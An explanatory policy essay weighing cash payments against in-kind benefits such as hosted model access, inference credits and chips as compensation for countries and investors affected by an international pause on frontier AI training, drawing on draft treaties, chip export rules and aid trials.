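# Cash payments versus in-kind benefits as compensation for pausing frontier AI

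## What a pause would cost other countries, and the forms compensation could take

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some researchers want governments to agree on a pause that would halt or cap the training of more capable models but let people keep using existing ones. A pause would impose costs on countries and investors that did little to create the risk from frontier AI. Some proposals would compensate them, partly out of fairness and partly because a pause works badly if important countries don't join.

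Compensation could take the form of cash payments, which the recipient may spend as it chooses, or in-kind benefits, which are specified goods or services such as use of an AI model, computing time or training for engineers. Cash payments here include debt relief and support for a government's budget. Few writers have asked directly which form would be better. Most of the relevant thinking comes from debates about how to share AI's benefits with poorer countries, whether aid works better as money or as goods, and what earlier arms-control and environmental treaties offered to reluctant members. The lessons of these debates apply to AI only by analogy.

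### What a pause would stop and what it would leave running

To train a model, a developer feeds very large amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do work. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or alter it with further training. Training and inference both use AI chips, specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres. The same chips can often do either job, so an inspector checking a pause has to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

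The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, built a full draft treaty around that measure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit whose staff regard AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. In their draft the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries join, and the rules depend on the size of the run:

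- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement bans training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.
- For models that predate the agreement, further training may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

A separate rule would bar anyone from keeping a cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. By the proposal's estimate, a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so a forbidden run on unmonitored chips would be possible but very slow. The ban itself would be severe, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 ×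 10^24 FLOP, three times the proposed limit.

Much AI activity would continue during a pause. People could still use existing models, and data-centre owners could keep their buildings and chips and sell inference under monitoring. The coalition's technical body could also exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and let some of those projects train above the limit.

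Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI models even under a cap on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that trend held, a training run at the limit three years into the pause would match one 27 times larger at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, which would make the pause more effective but also increase the losses to everyone waiting for better models.

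What a country loses, and so what it can claim, also depends on how long the pause lasts. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades. Finke proposes a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit in steps. A single payment at signing suits a five-year pause better than a thirty-year one.

### The state of the politics

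No governments have agreed to a pause of this kind, and no fund exists to compensate anyone for one, but calls to slow down multiplied in 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and leaders of other large AI companies backed the call (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026).

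The pacing that Amodei proposes falls well short of a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation instead. According to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, one provision would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that even that met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

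US policy points away from a pause. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, with companies policing themselves. Discussion of compensation is therefore some way ahead of political support for a pause.

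Delay could also limit which models a deal can offer. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models because they assume those models are not catastrophically dangerous to run. They say the controls would also have to cover inference if someone had already trained a model that was catastrophically dangerous to run or could do much of the work of AI development. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, the newest models, which recipients would most want to use, may be the hardest to include in a deal.

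### Who would lose what

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow the United States and China once their leaders understand the risks. They mention security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" as inducements, with economic sanctions in reserve. Members of the agreement could also own and make AI chips under supervision, while outsiders could not buy them. This is a reasonable offer to a country that has little computing capacity and wants more, but a much weaker one to Taiwan, which already makes most of the world's AI chips and would be joining an agreement to limit their use.

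Developing countries would mainly lose future benefits. They could keep the models they use now, but better ones would arrive later or not at all. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) notes that slower progress at the frontier could delay economic growth and advances in health care and education, and that the delay might affect developing countries most.

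The size of that loss is very uncertain. Some economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly, while others consider much faster growth a real possibility. Poorer countries might have waited a long time for the benefits even without a pause, given that about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. AI that replaces workers could also erode the advantage many of these countries have in labour-intensive industries, in which case a pause would delay harm as well as gains. A developing country could make a fair case for compensation, but the case would rest on a forecast of what the country would lose.

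A pause would reduce sales for the economies that export AI chips, memory or chipmaking machines, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The trade is unusually concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them.

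The draft agreement would let the coalition's governing council, at first just the United States and China, cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap would allow for replacing ageing chips and for modest expansion. AI chips typically last only a few years, so replacement orders would continue, and exporters would chiefly lose the growth they had planned for. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but each sale of chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus, because a factory can supply a country for many years after that country quits the agreement. If monitoring production proved unworkable, the fallback would be to ban new AI chips altogether, and exporters would lose all their sales of them.

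The companies, lenders and state funds that have financed AI data centres would lose returns. In many cases they invested expecting demand for both training and inference to keep rising. Under the draft agreement they could still earn money from inference, but they would lose most of the income from large training runs. If inspectors could not verify what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They mention one established route to payment, the clause of the US Constitution that requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. But a US court might not treat a limit on how owners use their chips as a taking, and the clause would not help someone whose data centre another government had restricted.

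The groups overlap. The United States sells chips, is home to many of the investors and would be one of the agreement's two leaders, so it would probably both pay compensation and hear claims for it.

### The forms compensation could take

Dennis and colleagues wrote about spreading AI's benefits to low- and middle-income countries, not about paying for a pause, but their classification is a useful start. They sort what a donor could share into three groups, by its place in the production of AI. Development resources are the computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods that a developer needs to build systems. Access to systems means use of a finished model, through an application, through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests, or by downloading the weights. Financial proceeds are a share of the money AI earns, which companies could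 pay out directly or governments could collect and pass on through aid budgets or a global fund.

Cash belongs in the last of these classes, and most in-kind benefits belong in the other two. The table gives an example of each main form.

| Form | Class in Dennis and colleagues | Example | What the recipient ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payment | Financial proceeds | A global fund pays a yearly grant to a country's treasury | Money for any purpose |
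| Hosted access: use of a model that runs on the provider's computers | Access to systems | A health ministry uses a frontier model through an API at a reduced price | A service that the provider can monitor, limit or end |
| Inference credits: prepaid hosted access or computing time for running models | Development resources or access to systems | A software firm receives a yearly allowance at a cloud company | A balance it can spend only on running models |
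| Chips | Development resources | A donor equips a national data centre that inspectors monitor | Hardware with a working life of a few years |
| Model weights | Access to systems | A university downloads a model and adapts it to a local language | A permanent copy that it can run and alter |
| Technology transfer: passing on equipment, designs, methods or skills | Development resources | A chip company helps to set up a plant that packages and tests chips | The ability to produce something itself |
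| Research funding | Development resources | Grants pay for a laboratory and its doctoral students | Trained people and research results |

A donor's control can vary within a class. Dennis and colleagues group APIs with downloadable weights because both let people use a finished model, but a provider can close an API account in an afternoon and cannot recall weights that someone has downloaded. The same is true of computing power. A cloud company can withdraw credits, but a donor that wants its chips back has to physically retrieve them.

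The distinction between cash and in-kind benefits is also unclear. A grant that can be spent only on a laboratory is money, but it gives the recipient much less freedom than unrestricted cash. A capacity purchase guarantee, a promise to pay for a fixed amount of chips or computing time whether or not anyone uses it, gives the seller money but ties it to a particular product. Dennis and colleagues had no reason to include such a guarantee, since their report is about poorer countries and the guarantee would go to chip exporters and compute investors.

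People who favour different forms of compensation tend to disagree about three things. One is what a benefit is worth to the country or company that receives it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that recipients may prefer money to goods or services of the same cost, because they can spend it on whatever they need most. That may not hold if the good or service is scarce, or if a government would struggle to buy it at any price.

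Another worry is proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, or of the means to build them, to more actors. A pause is supposed to limit a risk, so it would be odd to compensate countries with things that add to it. Chips, model weights and training methods all raise this worry to some degree. Money also raises it, though less directly, because a recipient could use it to buy any of these that others were willing to sell.

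The last is reliability, or whether each side would keep its part of the bargain. Rich countries have a poor record on promises of this sort. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. They also warn that a country that depended on shared AI could be worse off than before if the provider withdrew it. The payers worry that a government could take the money for several years and then start a large training run anyway.

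## The case for paying in money

The best argument for cash is that the recipient can buy either what the donor would have given it or something it prefers. In-kind benefits allow that choice only if the recipient can sell them. Economists developed this argument for food stamps and public housing, but it applies equally well to a government offered computing time.

### What a good is worth to someone who could have bought it

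Suppose a government has a budget of Y dollars, which it divides between AI services and everything else. AI services cost p dollars a unit. A donor can help in one of two ways:

- If the donor pays T dollars in cash, the government can spend Y + T dollars in any proportions it likes.
- If the donor gives AI services with a market price of T dollars, the government receives T/p units. It can buy more units on top, but it can't spend more than Y dollars on everything else, because it can't turn the services into schools or roads.

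The government could use the cash to buy T/p units of the services itself, so it could reach any combination that it could reach with the services. The cash also lets it spend more than Y on everything else. So the government is never worse off with cash and sometimes better off. *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2008), a review of the research, says that cash "weakly dominates". A good is therefore worth at most its price to anyone who could have bought it. The proof doesn't cover goods that nobody will sell, such as a model that its developer keeps private.

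How much a recipient loses by getting goods instead of cash depends on the quantity. Suppose a government compensated in cash would spend $40 million on AI services. If the donor instead gives it $25 million of services, the government buys $25 million less and spends the savings on something else, which leaves it exactly as well off as cash would have. Economists call a gift infra-marginal when it is smaller than what the recipient would have bought anyway.

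A gift of $100 million in services would probably be extra-marginal, meaning it would include more services than the government would have bought if given $100 million in cash. The government may well use the extra services, but it would have preferred to spend some of the money on other things. If it could resell the services at full price, the gift would be as good as cash, but that is unlikely with hosted access, where the provider controls the accounts.

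An in-kind benefit can be worth far less to recipients than its price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues put at a fifth or more of average yearly income in low-income countries. Few people would spend that much of their income on it, so a donor that valued each free subscription at $240 a year would be claiming to have given far more than recipients felt they had received. Cash avoids this problem because it is easier to put to other uses, or "more fungible" as Dennis and colleagues put it, than AI resources or access to AI systems.

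### Losses that AI services would not make good

Many people who would lose from a pause use AI little or not at all. A worker at a chip-packaging plant might lose a job, and a pension fund might lose interest on a loan to a data centre. A farmer without internet access might have gained from faster growth or cheaper medicines. Money would be much more useful to all three than free use of a model.

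Money is also easier to compare with a loss. Goods usually have more than one price, and the payer and the recipient will want to use different ones. *Testing Paternalism* (Cunha, 2012) describes a Mexican government trial that compared a food programme with cash. The government set the cash payment at 150 pesos a month, roughly what it paid wholesale for a box of food, but the same box would have cost villagers about 205 pesos in local shops. Similarly, the list price of an AI company's API can be well above the cost of running the model, so a treaty that promised a billion dollars of inference would have to specify which price applied. A treaty that promised cash would not, though someone would still have to estimate the loss.

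A drawback of cash is that everyone wants it, so every government would have a reason to exaggerate its losses. Currie and Gahvari describe in-kind aid as one answer to this problem in welfare programmes, because the rich don't apply for something that only poor people want. This would work badly here because an offer of AI services would attract the countries with the most use for them, which aren't necessarily the countries with the largest losses. Taiwan, for example, can already buy all the hosted access it wants. A compensation fund would do better to rely on records it can check, such as past exports and loan contracts.

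Cash doesn't directly give the recipient any AI capability. They could spend it on chips, but the draft treaty's rules on chip sales and monitoring would still apply.

### Ways of paying

The simplest method is budget support, in which the payer sends money to the recipient government's treasury and that government decides how to spend it. The United States has recently moved towards this method with ordinary aid. According to PDRI-DevLab (2026), a development research group at the University of Pennsylvania, it effectively shut its aid agency, USAID, and began bypassing charities to make large transfers directly to other governments. The group also warns that the older method, funding separate projects, has often distorted the work of recipients' civil services. A donated data centre with its own staff and reporting rules could easily become another such project.

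Budget support is hard to end. After donors cut aid in 2025, the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, found that official projections showed recipient governments spending less, with little sign of new revenue to replace the aid. If compensation stopped abruptly at the end of a pause, schools and clinics might lose funding, so payments should probably shrink over several years.

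Debt relief has a similar effect on the budget. When a creditor cancels or postpones repayments, the debtor government can spend the money at home. But the relief is worth only what the debtor would otherwise have repaid. Cancelling a billion dollars of debt that a country had already stopped servicing would free very little money, even if the creditor called it a billion dollars of compensation.

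A fund could also pay households directly. GiveDirectly, a US non-profit, already does this in several African countries by sending money to mobile phones and checking that the right person received it. Dennis and colleagues point out that people may object to outsiders deciding who gets money within a country, especially if the sums are large. Household payments might also be the fairest way to compensate citizens, but a government has to sign the pause agreement, and it may not see them as much of a reason to sign if it never handles the money. Splitting the payment between households and the treasury would be one compromise.

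The remaining proposals would give other countries a share of AI companies' earnings. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. This promise is easy to make while such profits are unlikely, but harder to keep once companies earn them. OpenAI began with a related rule that capped investors' returns and directed any excess to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI reportedly planned to drop the cap to attract investors. They also describe an international version of an "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends to other countries.

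These plans were designed for a world in which AI companies earn enormous profits, which a pause would probably reduce. The dividends would then shrink just when countries were owed compensation, and the Windfall Clause might never take effect. Countries that held the shares would also profit if the pause ended early. A fixed sum from the payers' general tax revenue avoids both problems. Dividends make more sense for sharing the gains after a pause.

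### Trials that compared cash with goods

Economists have tested the theory many times on households. Cunha analysed an experiment that the government ran in 208 poor villages in southern Mexico from 2003 to 2005, as it introduced its food programme. The government randomly assigned each village to receive boxes of about ten foods, 150 pesos a month, or nothing. Researchers surveyed about 33 households in each village before the programme and again about two years later.

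The box contained less food than families would have bought anyway, so in theory it should have worked like cash, and it largely did. After allowing for the difference between 150 and 205 pesos, Cunha found no statistically detectable difference between cash and the box in how much total food consumption rose. The box did contain more powdered milk than families would have bought, and their children took in more iron and zinc as a result. But a year of aid led to little difference in the children's height, weight, sickness or anaemia. Families given cash spent very little of it on alcohol, tobacco or junk food, and the food boxes cost at least 18 percent more to administer.

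The same experiment showed a weakness of cash. Handing out money adds to demand in local shops, while handing out food adds to supply. J-PAL's *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers in Mexico* reports that the resulting price difference came entirely from remote villages, where shops probably face less competition. Something similar could happen with computing if an agreement capped chip production. Many governments spending their compensation on the same limited supply would bid up the price, and each would get less than it expected.

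A fixed amount of goods also protects recipients against price rises. *In-kind transfers as insurance*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, shows that this protection is valuable when prices tend to be high at the times people most need extra income, and finds that this is true of food for low-income households in India. The price of using an AI model has been falling, which would make a fixed allowance worth less each year, but a cap on chips might reverse the trend. A fund could still pay cash and protect recipients against price rises by linking the payments to a price index.

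Food is fairly easy to buy, so it may be an unusually favourable case for cash. Two trials in Rwanda compared cash with more complicated programmes, closer to the packages of training and equipment that donors might offer as compensation. The economists Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin wanted to know what would happen if USAID gave people the money its programmes cost. They couldn't know a programme's final cost in advance, so they randomly varied the cash payments around their best estimate and later used the variation to work out the effect of a payment that cost exactly as much as the programme.

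*Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2023) reports the first trial, which studied poor families with young children or pregnant women in 248 villages. Some families were offered a nutrition programme that combined farming lessons, seeds, small livestock, hygiene training and savings groups. It cost less than $150 per household, and a family that took part in everything received training and goods worth about $70. After thirteen months, neither the programme nor a cash payment of equal cost had improved the main measures of children's diet and health. The programme had increased savings, while the cash had increased consumption and assets and helped families pay off debts. A cash payment costing more than $500 improved diets and slightly improved children's growth, but the trial did not test an equally expensive version of the programme.

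The second trial compared cash with job training. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022), in *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness*, followed 1,848 poor and underemployed young Rwandans. Some could take three ten-week courses in work skills, running a business and a trade, while others received between $317 and $750 in cash. Eighteen months after the trial began, cash of equal cost had done more for income, assets, consumption and well-being, and the training had done more only for business knowledge. The equal-cost comparison is a little uncertain because the researchers had to extrapolate. The training turned out to cost $332 a person, less than even the smallest cash payment with its overheads.

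The advantage of cash didn't last. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022) report in *Skills and Liquidity Barriers to Youth Employment* that about three and a half years after the treatment, the benefits of both had roughly halved, and they could no longer tell the two apart on most outcomes. Rwanda had gone through three strictly enforced Covid lockdowns by then, which may have hurt the businesses people started with the cash. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about short trials in which cash comes out ahead, particularly if the alternative is meant to build skills.

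For compensation between states, the trials are useful mainly as a check on the theory. They show that small gifts of goods work much like cash, that complicated programmes can use up much of their budget before it reaches anyone, and that poor people generally spend money sensibly. None of the trials offered AI services. They also gave money to people who would spend it on their own families, whereas a finance minister spends on behalf of others and may have different priorities. A payment large enough to matter to a national economy could also affect prices and the exchange rate in ways that a few hundred dollars per household does not.

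### Whether governments divert earmarked aid

The closest evidence on governments comes from studies of aid that donors gave for one purpose. If a donor pays for clinics that the government was going to build anyway, the government can spend its own money on something else, so the donor has in effect given it cash.

Governments seem to do this often, though estimates differ widely. NYU Development Research Institute's *Does health aid to governments make governments spend more on health?* (2010) summarised a *Lancet* study which found that governments in developing countries moved between $0.43 and $1.17 of their own money away from health for each dollar of health aid they received. At the top of that range, total health spending would fall.

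Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, argued that many earlier estimates were too high because they mixed aid that passes through a government's budget with aid that doesn't. When he separated the two, he found that technical cooperation, such as foreign experts and training, displaced little or no government spending on health and education. Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon (2013), in *The fungibility of health aid*, responded to a related paper of his by adding 23 countries and four years to the *Lancet* data. They agreed the distinction was useful but still found that governments diverted a significant part of the health aid they received directly.

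Donors tend to choose places where governments already spend little, which is a problem for all of these studies that experiments avoid. In Malawi, researchers asked 460 members of parliament and local councillors to decide which schools would receive real supplies, and told a random selection of them which schools already had foreign aid projects. The researchers report on a London School of Economics blog (LSE 2020) that politicians who learned of an aid project were 22 to 29 percent less likely to give that school anything. They didn't favour their political supporters any more than the politicians who weren't told. Many said they wanted to help schools that donors had overlooked, which is a good reason to divert aid.

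Finstein's *Crowd-out and Competition* found a less encouraging pattern in the Philippines, where a World Bank programme gave grants to community committees in randomly chosen municipalities. Local governments in those municipalities cut their own spending on public services by about 248 pesos (roughly $4) per person each quarter. The cuts were concentrated where elections were uncompetitive, presumably because politicians there had less to fear from voters. A more exploratory analysis suggested that some money had moved to budget lines associated with patronage.

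These findings weaken one of the main attractions of using in-kind benefits to compensate for a pause, which is control over what the recipient does. A government that already buys AI services for its hospitals could accept free ones and spend the savings on anything, including its army. The payer would then bear the extra cost of an in-kind programme and gain little control. This is less of a concern in countries that buy hardly any AI services, because they have little spending to divert. Free services there would mostly add to what the country already has, as technical cooperation seems to, but they would also exceed what it would have chosen to buy, and recipients value such gifts at less than their price.

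### Who would get the money, and who would have to approve it

A common objection to cash is that politicians and their friends would keep it. This is a real risk with budget support, especially in countries where voters can't easily remove a government, but paying in goods doesn't remove it. The politicians in Malawi were almost twice as likely to give school supplies to a school that a member of their family attended. Chips would also be valuable enough to steal. Hosted access is harder to steal, though a government could still reserve it for favoured ministries and companies. Where corruption is the main worry, paying households directly is probably a better remedy than switching to goods.

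In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that giving technology to people whose basic needs are unmet is often better than giving them money, because money, and official aid in particular, tends to come with conditions and distortions. They give the strong example of the mobile phone, which helped people in poor countries earn more, learn more and get help in emergencies. But part of their complaint is about the conditions that donors attach, and an agreement could leave those out, since the recipient would already be giving something in return by joining the pause.

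Voters in the paying countries may be a bigger obstacle. Currie and Gahvari conclude that the best general explanation for in-kind programmes is that taxpayers care about what recipients consume. In their example, a rich person has an income of 525 and a poor person has 100. The rich person cares a little about how much of one good, such as food or housing, the poor person gets. If the poor person receives 125 in cash, he buys 112.5 units of the good and spends the rest on other things. Given the weights in the example, the best outcome for the two of them together is to give him 125 units of the good instead, even though he would prefer the cash, because the taxpayer's satisfaction also counts.

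Taxpayers' preferences seem less relevant when the payment makes up for a loss, since someone who pays damages doesn't normally decide how the injured person spends them. But legislatures would have to approve the money, and they may be more willing to buy services from their own country's AI companies than to send cash abroad. Recipients might then do better by accepting services, if the offer is large enough. A country that values a dollar of inference credits at 60 cents would need about $1.67 in credits to match a dollar in cash. Even an approved sum may never arrive. US obligations for development aid, for example, fell from $55.4 billion in 2024 to $19.4 billion in 2025, according to Devex's *How US aid obligations fell by 65% in 2025*.

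## The case for paying in services the provider keeps control of

Compensating countries with hosted access and inference credits can cost the payer less than cash if the credits cost less to supply than they are worth to the recipient. If a country values a dollar of credits at 60 cents, it would need $1.67 in credits to match a dollar in cash. At a supply cost of 30 cents on the dollar, those credits would cost the payer only 50 cents. The provider can also end the service if the recipient breaks the pause.

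The case for cash assumes that the recipient can buy the good for about what the donor spends on it. This assumption is wrong if governments or companies ration the good, or if the provider's costs are far below its prices. Donors may also be willing to give services when they would not give the same value in cash.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, described how the United States and its allies could offer AI benefits to countries that accept safety rules. Cullen O'Keefe, who had earlier helped to propose the Windfall Clause, took the name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would make three commitments:

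- Safety regulation: each member makes frontier developers in its territory meet common standards for preventing catastrophes. Models without dangerous capabilities stay outside the scheme.
- Benefit-sharing: the countries that stand to gain most from frontier AI pay for programmes that spread the gains, especially to members in the Global South.
- Non-proliferation: members stop outsiders from developing or acquiring high-risk systems. They protect model weights against theft, control exports of chips and cloud computing, and perhaps build mechanisms into chips that block risky uses.

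The benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation, and export controls make membership valuable. The United States and its allies account for more than 90 percent of the value of the AI chip supply chain, so if a member broke the rules, they could expel it and cut off its access to frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe lists five forms the benefits could take: subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for inference, support for a country's own AI capacity, and cash. Recipients would choose among them and help design the scheme from the start. In a podcast interview, *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), O'Keefe says he is really not sure which form is best. One of his ideas is to build data centres for inference in the recipient countries, since inference data centres can be much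 smaller than those needed for training, and to add technical help so that the models work well in local languages.

He also says any benefit should be "robust to their defection", meaning that a country that leaves the agreement shouldn't keep chips or model weights that help it build dangerous AI. The five forms differ a lot on this. Hosted access does well because the provider can end it, and the country keeps only the work it has already done. A local data centre does worse because its owner would still have the chips, though a small centre would limit what anyone could train on them. Skills can't be taken back. Cash sent in instalments does better than one might expect, because the payer can stop the next one, but a government could save the earlier instalments and spend them on whatever the agreement had forbidden.

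Other proposals rely more on hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. This would probably attract governments that want to own their computers, but it gives the provider less control than hosted access does.

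Neither proposal is for a pause. Regulated development continues under Chips for Peace, so members can expect better models as well as the current ones. During a pause, the existing models alone would have to be attractive enough.

### Goods that money can't freely buy

Governments were rationing AI chips well before any talk of compensation. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, explain that close allies would have faced almost no restrictions and arms-embargoed countries such as China would have received no advanced chips. Most other countries could have imported the equivalent of up to 50,000 H100s each from 2025 to 2027, or twice that number if they signed an agreement with the United States.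 Approved companies could have exceeded the caps. Extra money would have done little to help a country at its cap get more chips, while signing the agreement would have doubled the cap.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The US still rations advanced chips, but in a different form. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the regulation in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where US officials fear that buyers will pass them on to other countries. It also restores older licence requirements for several other groups of countries and drops the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison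 Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The terms can change quickly. The US Commerce Department imposed these changes without first asking for public comments, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The November regulation makes it easier to rent computing power from an American company than to own chips. In the five named countries, the new licence requirement doesn't apply to chips for companies with US headquarters, provided the exporter reports the sale. So an American cloud company could equip a data centre in Brazil without the licence that a Brazilian company would need. But the regulation also restricts some renting, because exporters need a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre they know will supply large amounts of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries.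 China, which any serious pause would have to include, is one of those countries.

Companies also ration models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one of its most capable models in two versions. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that apply and show they are doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals. A national cybersecurity agency that failed to qualify for restricted access could not buy it with a bigger budget.

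A government can also stop sales. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for every customer. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access, while the companies Dragos and Cisco kept an earlier preview version. Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). For almost three weeks, no foreign government could have bought access to either model. The episode also gives recipients reason to fear being cut off.

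Rationing weakens the case for cash alone, because the recipient also needs permission to buy, but it doesn't show that services should replace cash. The United States could grant an import licence, or approve a country's hospitals and security agencies for Mythos, and also pay cash that the country could spend on chips, Mythos or something else. The recipient would usually be better off with this combination than with a fixed package of services, and granting permission would cost the United States almost no money.

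Recipients may also refuse to count permission as compensation if the payer created the shortage. A government that had just lost access to American chips might see regaining it as the end of a harm. Negotiating permission country by country would also be slow. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say the Biden administration needed months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company, and they doubt US departments have the staff to negotiate dozens at once.

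### When services are worth more than they cost

Let C be what the services cost to provide, and V the smallest amount of cash the recipient would accept instead. Services are better value than cash if V is greater than C, because spending C on cash gives the recipient C worth of value, while spending it on the services gives the recipient V. The list price matters only because it affects what the recipient could have bought for itself.

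Suppose a country receives credits with a list price of $3 billion. It uses $0.6 billion of them to replace services it already planned to buy, and values those at full price. It finds extra uses for another $1.2 billion, but would have paid only half the list price for those credits. It never uses the rest. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely for any large gift of credits.

| What happens to the credits | List price | Value per dollar of list price | Value to the country |
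|---|---|---|---|
| Replace planned spending | $0.6 billion | $1.00 | $0.6 billion |
| Pay for extra uses | $1.2 billion | $0.50 | $0.6 billion |
| Go unused | $1.2 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $3.0 billion | $0.40 | $1.2 billion |

If the credits cost $1 billion to supply, they give the country $0.2 billion more value than the same amount in cash would. If they cost $1.5 billion, they give it $0.3 billion less. Credits and cash are worth the same to the country when the credits cost 40 cents per dollar of list price to supply.

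A country could leave more than a billion dollars of free AI unused because a single request can cost so little. If a clinic gives Fable 5.2 patient notes of 5,000 tokens and receives an answer of 1,000 tokens, the request costs 8 cents at Anthropic's prices. At that rate, $3 billion would pay for 37.5 billion requests, more than four for every person in the world. AI agents that write software use far more tokens for each task, so a country with a large software industry could use up its credits much faster, but many of the countries in line for compensation don't have one.

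Public figures give a rough idea of what inference costs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, cites reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 percent in 2025, which suggests that it spent about 60 cents on inference per dollar of sales. That share has probably fallen since. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, so all compute and infrastructure cost about 55 cents per dollar of revenue, and that seems to include research as well as inference.

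At 60 cents per dollar of credit, supplying the $1.8 billion of credits that the country uses would cost $1.08 billion, and the credits would narrowly beat cash. Two other costs could change that result. If the country had already planned to spend its $0.6 billion with the same company, the company would also lose its $0.24 billion margin on those sales, bringing the total to $1.32 billion. If the company had to reserve computers for the full $3 billion in case the country wanted them, the cost would rise to about $1.8 billion. A sensible deal would therefore charge the payer only for the credits that the recipient used.

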